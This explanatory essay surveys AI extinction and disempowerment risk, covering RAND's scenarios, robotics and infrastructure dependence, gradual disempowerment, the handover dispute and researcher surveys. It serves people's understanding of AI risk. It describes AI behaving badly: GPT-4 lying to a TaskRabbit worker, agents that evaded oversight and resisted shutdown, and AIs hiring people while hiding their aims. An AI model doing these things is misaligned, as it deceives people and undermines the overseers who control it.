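A disease would also have to kill almost everyone to cause extinction. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity. Vermeer's team judged that a combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. Reaching everyone would be difficult, because communities that heard about the plague would cut themselves off, and something would then have to find them. The team could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction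 risk, and wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Vermeer argues that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole planet too hot to live on. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusions that this is "a true extinction threat" and that it potentially refutes the hypothesis. According to the report, however, it is "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in bringing this about.

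An AI would have to hide an enormous industry for this to work. Around 2018, scientists noticed that the level of a banned ozone-destroying gas was falling more slowly than expected, and they traced much of the extra emissions to eastern China. Emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, tens of thousands of times less than the amount in Vermeer's scenario. Instruments can't detect gas stored in tanks, but people would probably notice the number of tanks needed to hold that much.

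RAND concludes that extinction is not plausible in any of the three scenarios unless someone deliberately sets out to cause it, and that even then they would face major obstacles. This doesn't rule out AI ever causing extinction, because the team examined only three methods, left one of them undecided, and found that another could kill everyone if somebody carried it out. The team also noted that an attacker might combine methods, and that survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, points out that some past natural cataclysms might have wiped people out had they happened today.

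According to the RAND team, an AI would need all four of these things to cause human extinction: extinction as its objective, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. OpenAI's agents did some of these things in July, but only on computers and only until the staff noticed.

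RAND's first requirement, that an AI intend to cause human extinction, is probably too strict. Turner and colleagues' work on instrumental goals suggests that an agent might harm people because they are in its way, even if their extinction isn't its objective. RAND requires intent because a few people would otherwise survive, and something would have to hunt them down. But if an AI kept covering the planet with power stations and factories for its own purposes, it could eventually leave the survivors nowhere to live without ever hunting them.

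### Who would run the power stations?

The last of the four abilities is the furthest from existing, which some people find reassuring. An AI runs on chips that people make and electricity that people supply, so if it killed those people, it would soon stop working. An AI with the goal of staying in operation would therefore have a strong reason to keep them alive. Vermeer's team makes a version of this point about the disease scenario, in which the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

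For now, AI depends on people to maintain the infrastructure it runs on, because robots can't yet do even simpler work such as laundry. Power stations need fuel and repairs, and storms bring down lines. A machine that prints circuits on the most advanced chips has more than 100,000 parts, made by suppliers in many countries, and the factory around it needs very pure water and chemicals.

A data centre needs electricity every second, but it can go without new chips for years. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and blamed roughly 59% of them on the chips. If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 10% of its chips a year, and half would still have been working after six or seven years. An AI that had secured its power supply would therefore have some time to learn how to replace the other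 things it depends on.

An AI's dependence on human workers also protects fewer people than it appears to. The International Energy Agency counts about 76 million energy workers, under a broad definition that includes some people who make vehicles. That is less than 1% of humanity. Those workers need farmers, doctors and teachers for their children, so the number an AI would have to spare is much larger, but it is still not everyone. Dependence is therefore a reason not to cause extinction, a weaker reason not to cause mass death, and no reason not to take control, since people who have lost control can still run power stations.

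Dependence also wouldn't restrain a machine that doesn't recognize it or whose goals don't take it into account. Wiener's missile computer would have pursued victory in a war that cut off its own electricity if the rules of its game gave no points for having electricity afterwards.

For an AI to do without people altogether, machines would have to mine the metals, refine them, make the parts, assemble the robots, build the power stations and repair everything, including the robots that do the repairs. One can put a rough number on what this requires. If robots and the factories that make them last L years on average, then the machines must rebuild more than

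1 ÷ L

of the whole stock each year, or it will shrink. With a life of five years, that is a fifth of everything every year, with no human help at any stage. If the machines can rebuild more than this, their numbers grow, and the economy could become very large.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argue that AI would first direct human workers more efficiently, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, the robots and their factories could double about once a year, and that better technology would later shorten that time.

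If the number of humanoid robots doubled every year from the roughly 38,000 shipped in 2026, it would take 16 to 17 years to match the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. If factories had already made 13 million, it would take eight years.

The bank Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that there would be about 13 million humanoid robots in 2035 and a billion by 2050, which implies that the number would double about every two and a half years between those dates. According to figures Layne cites, annual installations of industrial robots rose from 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017, which implies a doubling every eight years.

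These estimates differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about who is buying. Morgan Stanley was forecasting ordinary sales. Factories in the 1990s bought the robots they had a use for, and could have bought many more if robots had been more useful. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would be physically possible if a robot could do nearly any job and its owners put most of its output into making more robots. Their figure is speculative, because nobody has run such an economy at any scale, and a shortage of one material or part, such as copper, could hold up production. I. J. Good's machines faced a similar problem with ideas.

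An AI might not have to build robots itself if people had already bought them. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that there could one day be millions of robots "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. The protection that comes from AI's dependence on people would then weaken gradually as more robots were sold, even if nobody intended any harm. RAND also says that robots will probably do more good than harm in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the risk if people applied them properly.

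### Acting through people

An AI without robots could pay or trick people into acting for it. This is one of the main points in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to Vermeer from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit. The reply argues that an AI that broke into a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange could hire people, so the state of robotics matters much less than RAND suggests.

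There is some evidence that an AI could get people to carry out physical tasks for it. When researchers tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, it got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out machines. The worker asked, half jokingly, whether it was a robot, and it replied that it had poor eyesight. The researchers had helped it, and the task was trivial, but the worker never learned that the client was an AI. Some people will commit serious crimes for employers they have never met. In March 2024 a group of men burned a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine, after the Russian mercenary group Wagner had recruited their organiser over a messaging app. Police arrested the organiser within weeks.

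That arrest points to a limit on this method. Each person an AI hires might ask questions, boast to a friend or go to the police, and a plan to kill millions would need many such people or a few with rare skills. The AI could give each person a small task that looks innocent, but they would still need the skill to do it. Most of the beginners in the Cambridge laboratory trial couldn't finish the core tasks even with advice from AI models.

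The reply is a little unfair to RAND, which did consider hired help. According to The Sociable, the report said that an AI in the disease scenario would need either human assistance or capable robots. People could help it start a plague, but once those helpers were dying along with everyone else, the AI would need machines to reach survivors in isolated places. So human helpers might be enough to cause mass death, but not extinction in a single attack.

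The Observatory's stronger objection is that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone to win. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after Germany bombed Rotterdam, killing about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any method and at any speed. RAND's calculations about survivors would then matter very little, because the survivors would be living under the AI's rule.

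The comparison is incomplete because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could occupy it, and the bombing persuaded them only because more bombers were on the way. An AI would need some equivalent, such as autonomous weapons, control of the power supply or a large number of people willing to enforce its orders. That would still be much easier than killing eight billion people, and permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Vermeer's team chose to study only extinction, so their results provide little evidence about loss of control.

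An AI that had gained control in this way would still depend on people at first, so it would have strong reason to keep them fed and working. It could also have them build the robots that would replace them. Many companies already plan to build such robots because they expect to sell them.

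## Could people be displaced without being attacked?

A company can replace its workers with robots without wishing anyone harm. But if enough companies, armies and governments let machines take over the work and decisions they depend on, people could slowly lose influence over these institutions without being attacked. This is called gradual disempowerment. It could happen even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked, so fixing misalignment wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

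### The argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the fact that economies and governments mostly serve people, if often badly. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, going on strike or refusing to buy things. But institutions also serve people because they depend on them. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because they can do useful work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.

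Even dictators need people who will obey them, and people can refuse orders that an automated army might carry out. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners trying to seize power planned an assault on the Russian parliament in Moscow. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to take part, and the coup soon collapsed.

If AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work, companies that keep people in charge of every decision would lose business to companies that don't, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. As institutions need people less, they would have less reason to look after them. AI would also make institutions better at the harmful things they already have reasons to do. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence politicians and public attitudes, and they could have done this more effectively with thousands of tireless AI lobbyists.

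Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can influence the governments expected to keep them in check, and that governments can likewise influence voters. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on lobbying against limits on AI, and weaker limits let them grow richer. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, nobody goes hungry, but everyone now relies on a government that no longer needs them.

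The argument ends with people permanently unable to command resources or influence what happens, which would be an existential catastrophe.

### A government that lives on machines

Suppose a country produces 100 units of output a year. Workers earn 60 and the owners of land and companies get 40, which is roughly how income divides in the United States. The government taxes all income at 30%, so it collects 18 units from wages and 12 from owners. It spends 5 units on schools. Without schools, wages would fall by half, so closing them would save 5 units but lose 9 in tax. Even a ruler who cared only about money would keep them open.

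Now suppose AI triples output to 300, but wages fall to 20. The government collects 6 units from wages and 84 from the owners of the machines. It has three times as much money as before and could afford better schools, but closing the schools would now save it 5 units and lose it only 3. Workers have also lost most of the leverage they had from striking, because wages now supply about 7% of the government's revenue, down from 60%.

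Votes can protect people whose work the government doesn't need, so the government wouldn't necessarily close the schools. Retired people pay little tax on wages and don't serve in the army, yet rich democracies spend enormous sums on their pensions, in part because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded by oil tend to answer less to their citizens, but Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. However, Norway still taxes wages and needs Norwegians to staff its courts and army. No country has tested whether votes would still protect people if the government needed nothing else from them.

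### Competition without a plan

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an evolutionary version of the argument in his book *Robot* (1999), which Joy quoted in his *Wired* essay. When a land bridge joined North and South America, mammals from the north drove many southern species to extinction. Moravec thought robots in a completely free market would do the same to people. Robot companies would compete with each other for energy, materials and space, driving up prices until people could no longer afford to live. He hoped laws and taxes would let people live off the robot companies for some time, and he regarded the robots as humanity's children, so the prospect bothered him less than it bothered Joy.

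Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, developed the idea in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Evolution can happen without genes, as long as things vary, copies resemble their originals, and some variants spread faster than others. AI models meet all three conditions, since developers make many versions, build new ones from the most successful and drop the rest. Whatever developers intend, Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AI, meaning AI that spreads at the expense of others.

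Suppose that companies with 1% of an industry's output let AI make decisions without human review, and that this makes them grow 10% a year faster than the others. They would have half of the industry after 48 years and 90% after 71. This would happen even if every manager at the other companies opposed it.

But evolution favours whatever spreads, and for now AI systems spread when they please the people who pay for them. Farmers have bred cattle for thousands of years and made them docile. Hendrycks's conclusion is more plausible where people no longer do the selecting, as would happen if AI agents chose which other agents to buy services from.

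Laws can also change which companies grow fastest. Factories that employed children had lower costs, yet rich countries mostly got rid of child labour by banning it. Banning unsupervised AI would be harder, because a country that banned it might fall behind others. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps unless countries agree on them.

### From losing power to losing lives

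People can starve while there is plenty of food. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen studied the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed at least two million people. He estimated that Bengal had 13% more food that year than in 1941, when there was no famine, though some historians dispute his figures. Rural labourers died because the price of rice had risen far beyond their wages. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which AI companies outbid people for land and energy, or businesses find it more profitable to serve machines and stop maintaining the supply chains that people need.

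This is the weakest step in the argument, because keeping people alive would be cheap. Giving everyone on Earth $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, would take about 5% of what the world now produces. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same payments would take about half a percent. It would be enough for somebody with power to want to do this. Everyone would die only if even the owners of the AI companies could no longer feed themselves.

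But the cost might rise if land became scarce. Farming uses nearly half of the world's habitable land, and a much larger economy might put that land to other uses. Sen also observed that no functioning democracy had ever had a major famine, because a government that must win elections has a strong reason to prevent one. So the danger to life depends on people losing both their income and their political power. It also depends on machines being able to run an economy without human help, and current robots can't yet do household tasks such as laundry reliably.

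### The missing jobs

There is some evidence that people have begun to lose work to AI. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, compared the number of white-collar jobs in the United States with the growth trend from 2005 to 2019. There are about 31.9 million such jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend predicts. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that companies were mostly failing to hire people rather than laying them off.

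The researchers say that AI may not explain the whole gap. Companies hired many people during the pandemic and may not have needed more, and higher interest rates discouraged them from expanding. The timing supports this caution, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old, few companies had reorganised around it, and the Federal Reserve had just raised interest rates from near zero to almost 5% in a year. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

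Other figures are more direct evidence of AI's effect. In industries that use a lot of AI, entry-level jobs' share of postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while their share in the whole economy hardly changed. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that some new graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as hard as one in a major recession. But software companies also hired heavily in the pandemic and are sensitive to interest rates, so even these figures can't isolate the effect of AI.

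Some employers may be reacting to what they expect AI to do. NPower (2026), a charity that trains people for technology jobs, held discussions with employers and the Burning Glass Institute in November 2025. The employers weren't yet replacing junior workers with AI, but they didn't know which jobs it would change, so many hired experienced people or contractors. Kulveit and colleagues had predicted that employers who expect machines to take over a job would stop training people for it, and would then need the machines more.

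*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), a Danish study by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that chatbots had no detectable effect on their users' pay or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that seemed exposed to AI, including software development, accounting and journalism, and linked their answers to official records. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time on average, but the study could rule out an average effect on pay or hours larger than about 2%. This is better evidence about cause than the American trend line, because it compares people who used AI with similar people who didn't. But the data end in 2024, before agents could do long tasks on their own.

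### Would new jobs appear again?

Past machines destroyed many jobs, but people found others. The economist David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 did types of work that didn't exist in 1940. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that the United States could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. But about 11 million workers might have to change occupation, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining.

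AI would be different if it could do the new jobs too. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI can increasingly do both, which leaves people without more complex work to move into. Earlier inventions such as the railway had created more work for horses, which carried goods to and from stations. Then engines became better at nearly everything a horse could do, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1918 to about 3 million in 1960.

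Economists reasonably reply that people can find work even if machines are better at everything, but only while machines are scarce. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on law. Similarly, people could do the tasks left over when scarce machines are used for more valuable work. But if running another machine costs less than feeding a person, the person's wage could fall below what they need to live on.

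Rising wages wouldn't rule out displacement either. While a few tasks still need people, automation can make those people more valuable, because the rest of the work can't be finished without them. In a model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. If the model is right, workers would seem to be doing well in the years just before the collapse.

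*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption. A chip shortage, or work that machines can't learn, would let people keep some bargaining power for longer, perhaps permanently.

### Owners, voters and laws

People can lose their jobs and keep their political power. None of the people affected by the 1.5 million missing jobs lost their vote. In 1932 nearly a quarter of American workers were unemployed, and they helped elect a government that created state pensions and protected trade unions. Many other people have worked all their lives under governments that ignored them. The employment figures are therefore weak evidence of disempowerment, even if AI caused the whole gap.

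Mass unemployment could still put democracy at risk. Gina Raimondo, the former US commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, told the Associated Press that unemployment could reach a level that would "destabilize our country and our democracy" (Boak, *AI is plowing through the workplace*, 2026). In November she said she had "almost no confidence" that the federal government would deal with the problem (The Harvard Crimson, *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively*, 2026). But her doubts are about one government's willingness to act, and after a crisis governments have often passed laws they had refused to consider before it.

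People who own the machines might keep control more easily than people who only vote. An AI company's directors can switch off a product that harms its shareholders. But the richest tenth of American households own almost nine-tenths of all household-owned shares, so this would protect a minority, and it may not protect them for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats survived this loss of power, though, and many of their descendants are still rich.

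It is also hard to tell how far the process has gone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of large corporate decisions that AI makes, or how complicated laws have become. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they had given up their authority, and says the idea still needs a formal definition. Without one, almost any use of AI could count as a step towards disempowerment, and nobody could show that it wasn't.

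### The dispute over handing over decisions

In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies publicly argued about whether people should ever give up this authority deliberately. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI once doing so is safe. They reason that if AI can prevent disasters better than any person, it would be wrong to refuse its help, just as it would be wrong to insist on human drivers if self-driving cars were much safer.

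Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had told The New York Times in February that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives or safety depend. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Neither man named Anthropic.

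Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes, and that people should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He said he opposes AI governing society but often favours AI completing a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same products as everyone else. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) argues that Amodei's writing does imply support for a handover.

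The remarks that Mills quotes don't show that Amodei wants AI to govern. Letting a machine drive an ambulance is very different from letting it run a country. But his distinction is less help against gradual disempowerment, because a government can hand over its work one task at a time. A tax office might let AI choose which returns to audit, then let it decide appeals, and later have it draft the rules. An elected minister would formally be in charge throughout, but by the end might be approving rules that nobody in the office could explain. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, similarly fears that within twenty years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

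The same problem affects Wang and Altman. All three men oppose a handover but work for companies that sell the automation that could cause one. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on long-term strategy, says many people in the industry expect AI to take control of companies and governments. He calls this a "silent consensus" and says people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In a lecture, he urged his audience to reject it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). If the people building AI believe nobody can stop a handover, they have little reason to try, which makes one more likely.

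On 30 November both companies proposed restraints. Altman called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development and announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new leading model to improve later ones. These measures would give people more time to notice a loss of control, but would not create a new reason for companies or governments to need people.

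## How likely do scientists think a catastrophe is?

AI researchers often give a "p(doom)", their best guess at the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. According to Axios, some use "catastrophe" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The guesses range from almost 0% to almost 100%. Roman Yampolskiy has given 99.99%, while Yann LeCun thinks a catastrophe from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

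People with extreme views get a lot of attention, so surveys should be a better guide to what scientists in general believe. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL), surveys a wider group of authors. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events.

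| Study | Date | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | How likely is future AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 3,718 authors of AI papers | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3.4% named existential risk |
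| Forecasting tournament | June–October 2022 | Superforecasters and AI specialists | How likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100? | Median 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for specialists |

The mean in Grace's survey is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose ten people answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. Their median would be 5% and their mean 16.3%, and the two highest answers would account for almost three-quarters of that mean. The real answers were about as spread out. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of them ranged from 0% to 70%. The 5% median is therefore the midpoint of a very wide disagreement rather than a figure most researchers agree on.

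The question set no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, so the 5% figure isn't an estimate of the chance of extinction.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers a narrower question, about catastrophes that happen because people cannot control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, although one kind of catastrophe can't be more likely than all kinds together. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning loss of control apparently made the danger easier to imagine. Researchers in the same survey also expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but at every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

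### Why 5% and 3% can both be right

Grace's survey and the UCL survey don't necessarily conflict, although newspapers could use them to report opposite conclusions about whether scientists fear extinction. Someone can believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe and still worry more about something else. Asked for their biggest worry about their house, most homeowners would probably mention the mortgage or damp, and few would mention fire, though nearly all of them have fire insurance.

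The UCL researchers sorted the answers into about 50 categories, and even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, although Grace's question includes much of what those two categories cover. Together, existential risk and these two categories account for between 4.0% and 8.4% of answers. We can't add their shares to get an exact figure because one answer could belong to as many as three categories. The worry that AI progress might slow down was as common as disempowerment, at 1.0%.

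The UCL team's survey shows that extinction is the main worry of very few researchers, but it didn't measure how many consider it a serious possibility. The team's own summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, therefore goes too far when it answers "Our survey suggests not".

O'Donovan and colleagues' better objection to Grace's survey is that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how unsure they are. Someone who answers 5% after years of study looks the same in the results as someone who picked 5% just to get to the next question. Still, a range from 0% to 70% shows that researchers disagree, unless people quote only the median.

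### Slowing down

Asking researchers what they want done may be more useful. In the UCL survey, four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said that it should (Tech Brew, 2025). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on "frontier" models, the most capable ones.

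Opinion may well have shifted in those two years, but the two results aren't enough to establish that. A researcher who rejects "as quickly as possible" might be happy with the present pace, and "slowing or stopping" groups people who want a little more time for testing with people who want a ban. The newer figure deserves little weight without the question's exact wording and the response rate.

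In another sign of unease, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July 2026. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked for the ability to slow down later, which is a weaker request than an immediate slowdown. As with the 2023 extinction statement, the signatures don't show how many people declined to sign.

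### The forecasting tournament

The specialists in the 2022 tournament thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Individual estimates varied even more, from about one in a million to 37%, leaving out the most extreme 5% at each end. The participants spent months exchanging arguments in teams, but the two groups hardly moved closer together. The institute later had a small group of worried experts and a small group of sceptics work on their differences for eight weeks. The worried group ended at roughly 20% and the sceptics at roughly 0.1%, close to where they had started.

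By 2025 the institute could score the tournament's short-term questions, and neither group was clearly more accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. They had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given 8.6%. AI models reached it that July. But people who scored well on the short-term questions didn't give noticeably higher or lower estimates of extinction risk than people who scored badly, so we can't use the scores to decide whose long-term estimates to trust.

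Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey on when AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. If superforecasters still think extinction is unlikely, they presumably expect very capable AI to arrive but doubt that it would kill everyone.

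### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his posts, including one in which he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The posts drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

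Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Manx Radio, he also said the risk from present models is low. He was worried about superintelligence that might come from recursive self-improvement.

Several well-known researchers then gave similar numbers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the probability at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate, though a month earlier he had told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but that at the current pace humanity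 would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go wrong.

Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, did not estimate a probability. He expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment, and says that most people could then die. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe, but now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. His change of mind is more informative than another 10% estimate from someone who has been worried for years.

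The highest of these estimates came on 3 October from Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies as a result of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He ties the estimate to that technology, not to a date. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he claims no precision for the figure and uses it to show that the most basic debates about AI safety are unresolved. He thinks they will stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now.

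Irving says that a superintelligence would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents. RAND's list of requirements also included the ability to keep running without human maintenance. If Irving is right to leave this out, perhaps because people would build the necessary robots themselves, today's clumsy robots are less reassuring than they seem.

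People tend to drop these conditions and deadlines when they repeat the numbers. The headline of a 21 September column in The Irish Times, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), brought Hubinger's deadline forward by about six years, perhaps by combining his number with Coxon's date. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 4% by 2030, while a 10% chance by 2030 would mean about 23% over ten years, more than twice Hubinger's figure.

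Two people who give the same number may also believe quite different things. Ignoring weaker AI, anyone's estimate for the next decade is roughly

chance that people build superintelligence by then × chance that it then kills everyone.

Someone who puts these chances at 50% and 20% gets 10%, and so does someone who puts them at 20% and 50%. If both learned that superintelligence was certain to arrive next year, the first person's estimate would rise to 20% and the second's to 50%.

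### What AI models say

Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, put Grace's question to 241 AI models from 33 developers in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much.

The answers don't amount to 241 separate votes for 10%, because the models learned from many of the same texts, including the published estimates. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, and warns that AI may convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

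The standard formula for correlated estimates shows how little the size of the sample adds. If every pair of n estimates has a correlation of r between their errors, the average of all of them is only as reliable as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Nobody knows the real correlation, but even at 0.1 it would be fewer than ten. The same applies to people who work at the same company, read the same papers and discuss their estimates over lunch, so a dozen researchers who say "about 10%" in the same week are not a dozen separate pieces of evidence.

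Copying doesn't obviously explain why more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The estimate from a typical model rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Kauk says capable models' estimates might reflect information about their own abilities, but that the study does not show this. These models may instead have been trained on more text, or retain it better.

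The danger is that someone asks a chatbot how risky AI is and publishes its answer of 10%, and the next generation of models then trains on that figure and repeats it.

### Who answers, and why

Low response rates weaken both surveys of researchers. About 15% of the people Grace and colleagues invited took part, and at least 38% of those who answered put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. The true share among everyone invited would be about 6% if none of the people who didn't respond held that view, and about 91% if all of them did. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the survey alone can't rule them out. For the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4%. They acknowledge that people interested in their questions were probably more likely to reply.

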